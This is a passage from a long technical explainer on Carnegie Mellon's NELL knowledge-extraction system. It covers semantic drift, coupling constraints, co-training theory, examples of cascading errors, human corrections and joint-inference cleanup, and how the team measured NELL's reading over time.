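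When $k$ is high, a small reduction in it greatly lowers the final share of errors. Lowering $k$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves it, from 50% to 25%. To get the same result by reading more carefully, the learner would have to halve $b$.

In a real system, $k$ would differ between categories, and $b$ would probably rise as the easy facts ran out. People may also delete errors, which the model leaves out. But the model still gives two ways to judge a safeguard, by whether it prevents new mistakes and by whether it stops old ones from producing more.

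### The five coupling constraints

Mitchell and colleagues list five kinds of coupling constraint in NELL. The way each constraint works suggests whether it should lower $b$ or $k$, although they didn't describe the constraints in those terms.

Mutual exclusion is the one most clearly aimed at drift. If NELL's ontology declares categories $C_1$ and $C_2$ mutually exclusive, then

$$C_1(x) \rightarrow \neg C_2(x),$$

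which means that anything in the first category is not in the second. For example, no beverage is an emotion. Suppose CPL finds the phrase "cup of sorrow" and proposes sorrow as a beverage. If NELL already has sorrow as an emotion, it has a reason to reject the proposal, which lowers $b$.

The constraint also lowers $k$. If sorrow does get into the list of beverages, patterns such as "hearts full of X" will look like beverage patterns. But these patterns also extract joy, anger and other words that NELL has already classified as emotions, and each of these counts as evidence against the patterns. The wrong belief is then much less likely to bring in others. In effect, mutual exclusion gives an open-ended category the negative examples that Yarowsky's two-way choice had from the start.

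Curran, Murphy and Scholz had already built a bootstrapping method around this idea. Their program learned many categories at once and allowed each term and each pattern to belong to only one. If it found the same term for two categories in the same round, it discarded the term. Murphy and Curran admit that the one-category assumption is far from realistic. "French" is both a nationality and a language, so a strict program has to leave it out of one list or both. They still found the method very effective at reducing drift.

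They also tested adding "stop classes", extra categories that people didn't want for their own sake but that could catch particular kinds of drift. The researchers ran the program with its categories in ten random orders, since the first category to reach a term could keep it. On average, 69% of the top 50 terms in each category were correct without stop classes, and 75% were correct with them. The results varied by about three percentage points between orders, so ordering alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

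NELL's soft constraints avoided some of the drawbacks of strict exclusion. People also didn't have to list every excluded pair by hand, because a new category usually inherited its exclusions from the more general category above it. They could override these exclusions where they knew of an overlap.

A constraint on argument types links relations to categories:

$$R(x,y) \rightarrow C_1(x) \wedge C_2(y).$$

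In zooInCity, for example, the check catches the pair (Bronx Zoo, Saturday). This lowers $b$ for relations, since many misread sentences produce a pair in which one member belongs to the wrong category. But if "Saturday" is already in the list of cities, the pair passes. Better categories therefore make relations more accurate, and an error in a category can weaken the check on every relation that uses it.

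A subset constraint has the form

$$C_1(x) \rightarrow C_2(x).$$

Every beverage is a food, so NELL should lower its confidence in a proposed beverage that its food classifiers reject. This gives it another chance to catch a new mistake, which lowers $b$. But the constraint can also spread errors to the broader category. If NELL accepts "sorrow" as a beverage, the rule implies that sorrow is also a food.

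NELL's learned Horn clauses had a similar double effect. The rule that infers an athlete's sport from the team's, for example, has the form

$$R_1(x,y) \wedge R_2(y,z) \rightarrow R_3(x,z),$$

with a probability attached. If NELL's other evidence strongly contradicts the conclusion, then one of the two premises may be wrong, or the case may be an exception to the rule. Used in this way, the rule helps to find errors and can lower both $b$ and $k$.

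The same rule can raise $k$ when NELL uses it to infer new facts. Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the other, and the rule holds in 93% of cases. The chance that both premises are true and the rule gives the right answer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.93, or about 75%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but it has weaker support than either premise. If NELL promotes it, it becomes training data too.

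Agreement between views is the remaining constraint. A view is one kind of evidence about a noun phrase, such as its spelling or the words around it. If functions $f_i$ and $f_j$ classify the same phrase $z$ from different views, NELL should try to make

$$f_i(z) = f_j(z).$$

For example, the ending of "Pittsburgh" suggests a city, and so does its appearance after "mayor of". Requiring such clues to agree should lower $b$ considerably, because misleading wording in one sentence is unlikely to coincide with a misleading spelling or list layout.

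Its effect on $k$ is less certain. One wrong belief in the shared knowledge base could lead several modules to make similar errors. Some modules also used similar evidence. CPL and OpenEval, for example, both used the text around a phrase, so their agreement was weaker support for a belief than agreement between CPL and the classifier that used spelling.

### When two opinions are better than one

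NELL's team wanted modules with different weaknesses because two modules that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated. In general, the chance that modules A and B both give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(A \text{ wrong}) \times P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}).$$

Suppose modules A and B are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 1 of 82 cases, or about 1.2%. If B is wrong half the time when A is wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time and both are right 85% of the time, so they are wrong in 5.6% of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, the second module adds nothing, and they are wrong in 10% of the cases where they agree.

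Mitchell had studied the theory behind this twelve years before NELL started. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes a program that has to recognize certain kinds of web pages. The program has two views of each page, the words on the page and the words in links to it. A page with the phrase "research interests" is probably a professor's home page, and so is a page that someone links to with the words "my advisor". In co-training, a separate classifier learns from each view, and each classifier labels new examples for the other.

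Their theory makes two main assumptions. One is that either view would be enough to classify every page correctly if the program knew the right function. Formally, each example is a pair $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and there are functions for which

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2).$$

Blum and Mitchell use a diagram to help explain how unlabelled data can be useful. Each page text is a dot on the left, each link text is a dot on the right, and a line joins them for every page that combines the two. Because the two views never disagree about the label, all connected dots must have the same label. One labelled page is therefore enough to label its whole connected group, and each unlabelled page can join small groups into larger ones.

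The same picture shows how drift can start. If the dots on the left are names and those on the right are text patterns, "Iris" has lines to patterns for women and to patterns for flowers. These lines connect two groups that should be separate, so a label can spread from one to the other. The assumption that either view is sufficient rules out such names, but they are common in ordinary language.

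The other main assumption is conditional independence, which means that among pages with the same correct label, the words on a page give no information about the words in the links to it. Blum and Mitchell prove that, under this assumption, a program can start with a poor rule in one view and reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples. The starting rule must accept a reasonable share of pages, and the target kind must be more common among those pages than among pages in general. The second view must also use a type of function that a program can learn efficiently from randomly mislabelled examples.

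To see why this works, suppose that 22% of a set of pages are home pages for university courses, and that the starting rule accepts any page containing "handouts". It accepts 10% of all pages, and 80% of those are course pages. The rule therefore misses 64% of the course pages and wrongly accepts 2.6% of the others. These labels are poor, but course pages make up 80% of the accepted group and only about 16% of the rejected group. Under conditional independence, the mistakes are random with respect to the words in the links. A classifier that looks only at links can therefore compare the two groups and learn which words indicate course pages, and with enough examples the mistakes average out.

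In formal terms, if $\alpha$ is the share of true members that the rule misses and $\beta$ is the share of non-members that it accepts, the proof requires only that

$$\alpha + \beta < 1.$$

In the example, the sum is about 0.66.

Without independence, the mistakes may not average out. If most pages with "handouts" belong to large lecture courses, and links to those pages tend to contain the word "lecture", the second classifier may learn to recognize lecture courses and miss seminars. The problem is severe for a program that bootstraps from a single view, because it learns next from the same features that produced its wrong labels. This happened with "shot in X", and more unlabelled text would not have fixed it.

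Blum and Mitchell themselves doubted that their independence assumption was realistic, although it seems plausible because different people usually write a page and the links to it. They point out that when it holds, only four pairs of functions agree with each other on all the data: the correct pair, its exact opposite, the pair that always answers yes and the pair that always answers no. Few real problems are so easy that unlabelled data could narrow the choice to four pairs and leave the program needing only a slight hint to pick the correct one.

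They also tried co-training on 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments, 22% of which were course home pages. The program started with three labelled course pages and nine others. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers added the one page they most confidently accepted and the three they most confidently rejected, for up to 240 self-labelled examples in all. The table gives the error rates on pages held back for testing, averaged over five runs:

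| | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| With co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain few words. The experiment covered only one kind of page and one data set, but it suggests that co-training can work when its assumptions hold only roughly, since nobody would expect the words on a page and in its links to be exactly independent.

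### What agreement can and cannot rule out

In 2004, *Co-Training and Expansion*, by Balcan, Blum and Yang, replaced the independence assumption with a much weaker condition. Roughly, there must always be enough examples that only one of the two views can classify confidently, so that the classifiers can keep learning from each other's labels. In exchange, the proof requires strong learning algorithms that are never confident and wrong. NELL's modules were sometimes both, so this result doesn't guarantee that NELL would work either.

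Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave a more general account of when unlabelled data helps. They add a measure of compatibility to the usual theory of learning. A function $\chi(h,x)$ gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well a proposed solution $h$ fits what people believe about the problem, judged on an unlabelled example $x$. The average shortfall from a perfect score is what they call the unlabeled error rate:

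$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\chi(h,x)].$$

For co-training, $\chi$ is 1 when the two classifiers agree and 0 when they disagree, so the unlabelled error rate is how often they disagree. A program can measure this without any labels and discard pairs of classifiers that disagree too often. It then has fewer pairs to choose from, so it needs fewer labels. In the most favourable case, where the views are independent and each classifier separates the two classes by a weighted sum of features, Balcan and Blum prove that one labelled example is enough. Blum and Mitchell's earlier result required enough labels to find a weak starting rule.

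Unlabelled data helps more when the correct solution comes closer to satisfying the assumption and when the assumption rules out more wrong solutions. NELL's rule that no beverage is a city is almost entirely true, but it rules out little if the program rarely confuses the two. A rule that no athlete is a coach would catch many more confusions, but it would be wrong about the many coaches who used to be athletes.

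Agreement alone also permits some very bad solutions. Two classifiers that accept every phrase as a city agree perfectly and have an unlabelled error rate of zero. Mutual exclusion prevents this, because the same phrase cannot be a city, a beverage and an emotion. Two classifiers that reject every phrase satisfy both constraints, so seed examples are needed to show that at least some phrases are cities. Using several constraints at once helps because each rules out mistakes that the others would allow.

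### Coupled and uncoupled learners

NELL's team tested this idea before the program started running. In *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) trained extractors for 30 categories and relations together, using an ontology to constrain them. These were much more accurate than extractors that learned separately. The researchers had expected separate learners to produce sets of facts that were internally consistent but wrong, as when a list of women's names turns into a list of flowers.

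In 2010 the team added web lists to the comparison, which had covered only text patterns. It tested CPL and CSEAL against versions of the same programs without the coupling constraints, and coupling again improved accuracy overall. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between NELL and an unrelated program, because much of the learning method stayed the same. However, the tests were short and may reveal little about $k$, because in the toy model two learners can look similar for the first few rounds and end up far apart.

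Coupling also works better for some categories than for others. When Murphy and Curran applied mutual exclusion to 25 broad classes of common nouns, it worked well for narrowly defined classes such as animals and poorly for classes such as cognition. Words for animals tend to occur in similar contexts, while words for mental life occur in varied contexts and often have other meanings. Mutual exclusion can't help much if the patterns for a category are too vague to distinguish it from others.

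The pace of learning also mattered. In an experiment with two-word names, Murphy and Curran's program added five names to each category in every round. When it also added ten new patterns per round, 73% of the top 50 names were correct, compared with 52% when it added one pattern and 59% when it added 100. They reasoned that a program that adds too few patterns has trouble reaching new names, while one that adds too many accepts patterns that don't represent the category. Carlson similarly slowed learning by limiting each predicate to five new text patterns per iteration.

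An error can get through if it violates no constraint. Suppose NELL mistakes a suburb for a city. A suburb is a place, so it passes the subset rule, and it is not a beverage or an emotion. It may have a mayor and a zoo, as a city might. Web pages often list suburbs and cities together, so CPL and CSEAL may both propose it. To catch this, NELL would need a separate category for suburbs, or a person to point out the mistake.

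## Which errors spread through NELL all the same, and who removed them?

Coupling did not stop NELL from drifting. Carlson and colleagues measured the drift in the prototype's first 67 days. Of the 242,453 beliefs that NELL promoted in that time, 95% were about categories and 5% about relations. NELL promoted almost 10,000 beliefs in the first iteration and a few thousand in each later one, so it kept finding things to add. To see how many were correct, Carlson and colleagues split the run into three periods, drew 100 beliefs at random from each, and had several people judge them. The last column of the table multiplies the estimated share of errors by the number of beliefs:

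| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Wrong beliefs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Precision, the share of beliefs that are correct, was 74% for the whole run, and about half of all the errors entered the knowledge base in the last third. With a sample of 100, each estimate has a margin of error of six to ten percentage points. The fall from 90% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance, but the step from 71% to 57% is less certain.

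The judges were fairly lenient. They accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, and ignored stray adjectives, as in "today's Chicago Tribune". They accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable but rejected "right posterior" as a body part. A person with imperfect English might have made many of the same mistakes as NELL. For example, it had listed "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group and recorded that Southwest Airlines had a corporate office in San Diego.

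### A few bad categories

The team also picked 14 predicates at random and judged 25 beliefs from each period for each of them. These are nine of the 14:

| | Precision, 1–22 | 23–44 | 45–66 | Promoted, 1–22 | Promoted, 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recordLabel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,384 | 748 |
| athletePlaysForTeam | 100% | 100% | 100% | 113 | 39 |
| vertebrate | 100% | 100% | 96% | 1,196 | 714 |
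| city | 92% | 80% | 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| restaurant | 96% | 88% | 92% | 242 | 523 |
| magazine | 96% | 68% | 80% | 1,235 | 664 |
| teamWonTrophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 119 | 174 |
| productType | 28% | 44% | 20% | 35 | 195 |
| cardGame | 40% | 20% | 0% | 584 | 2,472 |

Nine of the 14 predicates were still above 90% in the last period, although the knowledge base as a whole was at 57%. Most of the difference comes from how many promotions each predicate had. A simple average over the 14 predicates gives 80% for the last period, but weighting each predicate by its number of promotions gives 59%. Card games made up about 5% of this group's promotions at the start and 34% at the end. Without them, the weighted average falls only from 95% to 89%.

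Most of the decline in this sample came from one bad category that grew while the good ones slowed down. NELL promoted fewer cities as it used up the well-known ones, but it could go on finding false card games indefinitely. The sample covered only 14 of 178 predicates, and card games were not the only problem. The project's overview page, preserved by History of Information, reports that after six months NELL was reading three quarters of its predicates with 90% to 99% precision, and many of the rest with 25% to 60%. The team wrote that it was still trying to understand why NELL got better at some kinds of information and worse at others.

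### From cookies to files

One of the failing categories was baked goods, and Carlson and colleagues traced one of its errors in detail. NELL correctly believed that cookies are baked goods. But many web pages also tell people to check that cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, are enabled in their browser. The text-pattern module, CPL, mistook these cookies for the food and learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods. It then used the pattern to extract "persistent cookies", a kind of browser file.

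One pattern was not enough to promote "persistent cookies" to the knowledge base. But CMC, the module that classified phrases by their form, had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it gave "persistent cookies" a high probability of being one. With two modules supporting the phrase, NELL added it to the knowledge base.

The team had counted on the two modules making different mistakes, but here both had learned from the same belief about the ambiguous word "cookies". Things that people enable in a browser are much more likely than other things that aren't baked goods to have names ending in "cookies", so once CPL had made its mistake, CMC was very likely to make it too, and their agreement added almost no evidence. Deleting the original belief would not have been a proper fix, because cookies really are baked goods.

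Mitchell described a later stage of the same problem to The New York Times, in an article that the blog Moral Machines (2010) reposted. NELL correctly classified pies, breads and cakes as baked goods, but then added "Internet cookies". Because it had read a sentence about someone deleting Internet cookies, a similar sentence about deleting files led it to add "files" as well. A pattern such as "I deleted my X" would then add photos and emails. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes". He corrected the entry for Internet cookies by hand and restarted NELL's learning of the category.

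The category of emotions drifted more gradually. By iteration 100, NELL had 2,636 emotions and 490 patterns for finding them. In slides from October 2010, Mitchell and colleagues compare the earliest members and patterns with the latest ones at that point. The early members include shame, guilt, envy and concern, and the early patterns include "tears of X" and "heart filled with X". The latest members include "full support", "policy relevance", "practical assistance" and "split personality", and the latest patterns include "other countries have expressed X" and "matters of mutual X".

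"Concern" may link the two groups. It is an emotion, but governments also express it in official statements, along with full support. No single step in such a chain looks absurd, so this kind of drift is harder to notice than files classified as pastries.

### Errors with other causes

Ambiguous words caused only some of NELL's errors. The false card games, such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", came mainly from web spam about casinos, according to Carlson and colleagues. CPL treated a run of adjectives and nouns as a single noun phrase, so a string of advertising keywords could pass as a name. Spam also undermines the assumption that wrong facts seldom recur, because spammers put similar text on many pages.

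Other mistakes came from dividing text in the wrong places. NELL promoted "Proceedings" as a publication, probably because CPL had kept only the first word of a longer title. The emotions NELL added late include "fearand" and "interest toall", where words had run together. More accurate beliefs would not have prevented these errors, since NELL had no way to relearn how it divided text into phrases. In the error-feedback model, they count toward $b$, the error rate a learner would have even with a clean knowledge base.

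Some predicates had no rival category to limit them. Mitchell and colleagues report that fewer than half of NELL's 1,000 most confident answers for "machine learning author" were correct. Many of the wrong ones were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut. NELL had no category for authors on human-computer interaction, so it could not use them as negative examples. The relation productType had a similar weakness. It was supposed to link a product to the kind of thing it is, but NELL accepted pairs such as ("Microsoft Office", "PC") because the ontology required only that the second member be an "item", a category that fits almost anything. Carlson and colleagues thought a narrower category for product types might have made the check stricter.

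The category planet had a different problem. NELL soon found nearly all its members but did not detect this and kept searching, so it proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". For a category this small, any further candidate is likely to be wrong, however well the program reads.

NELL had many correct members for positions on a sports team, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but it also came to accept phrases ending in "layer", such as "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Mitchell and colleagues note that some phrases with this ending do name positions, though most don't, and that NELL had no easy way to find this out. They do not say how the error started, but NELL may have seen positions whose names end in "player", which also ends in "layer". Each false member would have given the classifier another example of the ending it already favoured.

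Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the overall decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, so it later needed more accurate methods just to keep the same precision. It also trained on its own mistakes, which led to more mistakes. In the model, harder facts raise $b$, and the term $kE$ represents the effect of old errors.

The planet category clearly ran out of easy facts, and the baked goods category clearly suffered from feedback, but these examples don't show how much each cause contributed to the fall from 90% to 57%. To find out, researchers could copy the knowledge base, remove the errors from one copy, let NELL continue from both, and compare the beliefs it adds next. The cleaned version should do much better if feedback was the main cause, and about as badly as the other if NELL had mostly run out of easy facts. Carlson and colleagues did not report such a test.

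### Corrections by hand

During those 67 days, people's only role in the learning was to approve or reject inference rules. The Rule Learner proposed an average of 66.5 new rules each time it ran, and people reviewed them in a few minutes and approved 92%. The rejected 8% could have done a lot of damage. One rejected rule in Mitchell's slides would have placed every basketball team in the NBA, the main North American professional league. NELL gave this rule a probability of 0.94. Its knowledge base contained 35 teams that fit the rule, none that broke it, and 35 more whose league was unknown. NELL therefore had no evidence that the rule was false, but a person who had heard of college basketball could reject it at a glance.

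In June 2010, at about iteration 100, the team began to review NELL's beliefs. People spent about five minutes on each predicate and repeated the review every ten iterations, or roughly every two weeks. For 182 predicates, that comes to about 15 hours per review, though Carnegie Mellon University described it at the time as a few minutes of scanning for errors. The original plan was for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, which is at most three and a half hours in two weeks.

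In the first review, three quarters of the predicates needed little or no correction, and 45 needed a lot. To fix the worst cases quickly, the reviewers chose the iteration at which a predicate had started to go wrong, deleted everything NELL had extracted for it since then, and labelled some of the errors as negative examples. This also deleted correct beliefs, but the reviewers didn't have to trace which mistakes had led to which others.

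The knowledge base's precision was 71% before the reviews and about 87% in a spot check in July. This increase does not show whether the feedback improved NELL's reading, because people had just removed many of the wrong beliefs, which would have raised precision even if NELL's reading had not changed.

By November 2014, after 58 months, NELL had received 85,088 items of negative feedback, each marking a belief as wrong. This averages 1,467 a month, or 2.4 a month for each predicate, though the amount fell over time. According to Mitchell and colleagues, 31% of the total, or about 26,000 items, arrived in an early burst between iterations 100 and 166, and they think this temporarily raised NELL's accuracy. Members of the project supplied most of the feedback in the first two years. Later, most came from visitors to the website and, according to the 2018 article, from people who followed NELL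 on Twitter.

Most of the labels people gave NELL were corrections, which are missing from the usual summary, in which people supplied a dozen examples per predicate and the program did the rest. By 2014, NELL's ontology had 607 predicates, so a dozen examples for each comes to about 7,300, and people had later marked more than eleven times as many errors. Those corrections still equaled only about 4% of the roughly two million high-confidence beliefs NELL held that year, so by the number of labels, Mitchell and colleagues are fair in calling its experience "primarily self-supervised".

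The corrections also had more effect than their number suggests. Reviewers spent extra effort on the failing predicates, and one deleted belief could prevent many later errors. The reviewers had information that NELL could not get from its own beliefs, such as the fact that a browser cookie is not food.

NELL's first six months are the best evidence for self-supervision, because people had not yet corrected any of its beliefs. Starting from a dozen examples of each predicate, it learned about three quarters of its predicates with at least 90% precision. It failed on the other quarter, and nothing in those six months suggests that it would have recovered without help. Results after June 2010 reflect both NELL's own learning and people's corrections, and Mitchell and colleagues report no parallel run without corrections to separate the two. Mitchell told The New York Times that his ideal was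 a computer that could keep learning with no human assistance, and that NELL had not yet achieved this.

### Cleaning by joint inference

Other researchers tried to remove errors automatically. They started from a weakness of the early Knowledge Integrator, which rejected any candidate that conflicted with an existing belief. Jiang, Lowd and Dou (2012), in *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*, give the example of "Los Angeles county". NELL accepted it as a city because the evidence for a city arrived first, and then could not accept it as a county, although the evidence for a county was stronger.

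Their alternative was joint inference, which considers many candidates together and looks for the combination that best fits all the evidence. They used a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with a weight on each. If $x$ is one way of marking every candidate true or false, its probability is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Bigr),$$

where $n_i(x)$ is the number of cases in which rule $i$ holds, $w_i$ is the weight of the rule, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ontology's constraints have infinite weight, which rules out any combination that breaks them. NELL's confidence in each candidate supplies a finite weight.

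Suppose the evidence for "city" has a weight of 1 and the evidence for "county" a weight of 2. The constraint rules out both being true. The other three cases have relative weights of $e^0 = 1$ for neither, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ for city, and $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for county. The probability of "county" is therefore 7.4/11.1, or about 67%, and that of "city" is about 24%, regardless of which one NELL found first.

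Jiang and colleagues applied this to NELL's knowledge base at iteration 165, using 23 predicates, mostly about sports. They labelled 4,511 candidates for testing and another 9,887 for training. To keep the computation manageable, they included only candidates within two links of the ones they wanted to judge.

A year later, *Knowledge Graph Identification* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) used a faster method, probabilistic soft logic, which lets a statement have any degree of truth from 0 to 1 and penalizes each rule according to how far it is from being satisfied. The paper also combined evidence about different names for the same thing. NELL had at least six names and spellings for Kyrgyzstan, which it had labelled both a country and a bird. It had also assigned high confidence to Bishkek being the capital of the "Kyrgyz Republic". The ontology allowed only countries to have capitals,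 so this was evidence that Kyrgyzstan was a country.

Suppose it is true to degree 0.9 that the two names refer to the same place, and true to degree 0.9 that the Kyrgyz Republic is a country. Soft logic gives the combination of two statements $p$ and $q$ the value

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1),$$

which is 0.8 here. If "Kyrgyzstan is a country" currently has a value of 0.5, the rule falls short by 0.3, and the program can reduce the penalty by raising that value. This in turn makes "Kyrgyzstan is a bird" harder to maintain, because the ontology says that a country cannot be a bird.

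Pujara and colleagues used the same test set, so the results are comparable. Recall is the share of correct candidates that a method accepts, and F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as $2PR/(P+R)$. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks correct facts above wrong ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
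| NELL's own promotions | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.765 |
| Modules' average confidence, with one cutoff | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Markov logic, no human labels | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.721 | 0.840 |
| Markov logic, with human labels | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| Soft logic, near the test facts only | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
| Soft logic, all candidates | 0.709 | 0.929 | 0.804 | 0.718 |

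Both methods have a much higher F1 than NELL, mainly because they accept more of the correct candidates. Precision improved only slightly in the best Markov logic version and fell in the others. NELL most needed a way to remove errors, and joint inference was therefore less successful at this than the F1 scores suggest. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to NELL, because its promotion rules were deliberately cautious, while Pujara and colleagues chose cutoffs that gave their own method and the simple confidence baseline the highest F1.

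That baseline averages the modules' confidence and applies one cutoff, with no joint reasoning, yet it reaches an F1 of 0.828. Human labels also account for much of the improvement in Markov logic. A version that used labels to adjust NELL's confidence scores, but ignored the ontology and the text patterns, reached 0.819. Adding the constraints to that version helped more with ranking, where the score rose from 0.804 to 0.874.

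The last row of the table is the most relevant to NELL, which had to judge its whole knowledge base. When Pujara and colleagues included all the candidates, they got 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes, but precision and the ranking score both fell below NELL's. They explain that the smaller test was too easy because it left out much of the contradictory evidence. They also suspect that the rule weights the program had learned in the easier setting did not suit the full one.

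The method could still pick out a smaller set of reliable facts. Pujara, Miao and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL*, ran a version of it on more than a million candidates from iteration 194 and had a person judge samples of the output. Precision was 96% for the top 1% of facts, 90% for the top 10% and 74% for the top quarter.

Joint inference can correct an error only when other evidence conflicts with it. It can correct "Los Angeles county" because the evidence for a county conflicts with the evidence for a city. If NELL has no category for browser files, and both its text patterns and its spelling classifier support "persistent cookies" as a baked good, joint inference may only strengthen the mistake. Both groups also cleaned a single snapshot. They did not put the cleaned beliefs back into NELL to see whether it would then learn better patterns,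 so we can learn little from their results about how far joint inference would have reduced $k$.

NELL does not appear to have adopted either method. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they were upgrading the Knowledge Integrator to use Pujara's method, but in 2018 they still only hoped to make the upgrade.

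## Did NELL read better after seven years?

In the 2010 run, NELL's knowledge base kept growing, but the new beliefs became less and less accurate. To find out whether NELL was improving, the team therefore had to measure its reading separately from its store of facts.

### The size of the knowledge base

Mitchell and colleagues counted 89 million beliefs in November 2014, after 886 iterations. NELL held 2 million of them with high confidence. By 10 July 2017, after 1,064 iterations, the total was 117 million, with 3.81 million held in high confidence. The final report by Carnegie Mellon University has figures for the start of its contract in October 2012 and for the time of writing:

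| | All beliefs | High-confidence beliefs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 15 million | about 350,000 | 2.3% |
| November 2014 | 89 million | 2 million | 2.2% |
| July 2017 | 117 million | 3.81 million | 3.3% |
| October 2017 | about 120 million | 3,967,568 | 3.3% |

In 2014 the team noticed that the growth in high-confidence beliefs had begun to slow, partly because NELL had already found nearly all the members of some categories. Growth then sped up again, and over the next 178 iterations the number of high-confidence beliefs nearly doubled, while the total number of beliefs rose by 31%. NELL was gaining about 10,000 high-confidence beliefs per iteration, compared with an average of about 2,300 over the first 886 iterations.

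Mitchell and colleagues attribute the continued growth in NELL's beliefs partly to new predicates, which gave it new kinds of facts to collect. In 2017 the team also more than doubled the collection of web pages. Either change could raise the number of beliefs even if NELL read no better.

The totals also vary by source. In *NELL2RDF*, Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues (2018) converted NELL's data into a standard format for sharing on the web. Their files came from iterations 1070 and 1075, soon after the count of 117 million, but they reported just over 50 million candidates, of which about 3.6 million were promoted. A later release, described in Hugging Face's *Never Ending Language Learning (NELL)*, has 32.7 million candidates from iteration 1110 and 2.77 million beliefs from iteration 1115. Neither source explains the differences. NELL may have deleted many beliefs in its last year,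 or the released files may leave out entries that the NELL team counted.

### Russell's objection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that NELL had confidence in only 3% of its beliefs and relied on human experts to remove the false or meaningless ones. His examples were the beliefs that Nepal is a country also known as the United States and that "value" is an agricultural product usually cut into "basis".

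The percentage is right, since 3.81 million is 3.3% of 117 million. But the other 97% were candidates, which NELL had recorded but not accepted. In 2010, Carlson and colleagues had made it a design principle that the knowledge base should distinguish high-confidence beliefs from weaker candidates and keep the evidence for each. The distinction is easy to miss in the later papers, where the team calls all 117 million entries beliefs.

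NELL kept weak candidates because it might find more evidence for them later. The Hugging Face data card gives the company Aspect Medical Systems as an example. In February 2011, at iteration 215, the module for lists and tables (SEAL) found the name on two web pages and proposed it as a biotechnology company. In March 2018, at iteration 1103, the text-pattern module (CPL) proposed the same category because the name occurred in phrases such as "research support from X" and "unrestricted educational grant from X". The Knowledge Integrator promoted the candidate ten days later with a score of 0.92. If NELL had discarded the candidate in 2011, it would have had evidence from only one module in 2018.

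So the 3% doesn't measure how often NELL was right. NELL could have raised it to 100% by deleting every candidate, without reading any better. For the same reason, the rise from 2.2% to 3.3% after 2014 is poor evidence of progress.

Some of the candidates were certainly true. In the test set from Jiang and Pujara's joint inference experiments, NELL had promoted only 58% of the correct candidates. But those were mostly facts about sports. Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how many of the remaining 113 million candidates were correct, and most may have been noise.

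Russell's complaint about human cleaning is harder to answer, because people did mark tens of thousands of wrong beliefs. High-confidence beliefs could also be false. For example, two modules both classified "persistent cookies" as baked goods. The data card says NELL's scores "are not actually probabilistic", so a score of 0.9 does not mean a belief has a 90% chance of being true. Mitchell and colleagues do not report what share of the 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs was correct.

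### Reading the same pages with different knowledge bases

The team defined better reading as extracting more from the same text, more accurately. To test whether NELL had improved, they recreated earlier versions of it from old copies of its knowledge base.

For the first evaluation, Mitchell and colleagues chose ten knowledge bases, ranging from iteration 166 to iteration 886. They trained NELL on each one, together with unlabelled web text, and had it read the 500 million ClueWeb09 pages and the live web as of November 2014. For each of 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations), it listed its 1,000 most confident answers. The 2018 article added iterations 960 and 1026, from November 2015 and November 2016.

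NELL reached iteration 100 in June 2010 and iteration 215 in February 2011, so iteration 166 must date from the second half of 2010. The test therefore covers about six years of learning and leaves out NELL's first months, before people began to correct its beliefs.

Each version of NELL produced up to 31,000 answers, too many for people to check. For each predicate, the team judged the top ten answers, 20 chosen at random from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000. Each answer sampled from the last group represents 45 answers, so the estimates are much less exact for the lower ranks than for the top. Versions often gave the same answers, so the team had about 350 different ones to judge per predicate, or roughly 11,000 in all.

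The team summarized these judgements as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the correct answers stand near the top of the list. For a single list of $n$ answers, a common formula for average precision is

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\, r(k).$$

Here $r(k)$ is 1 if the answer at rank $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers among the first $k$, and $R$ is the number of correct answers on the list.

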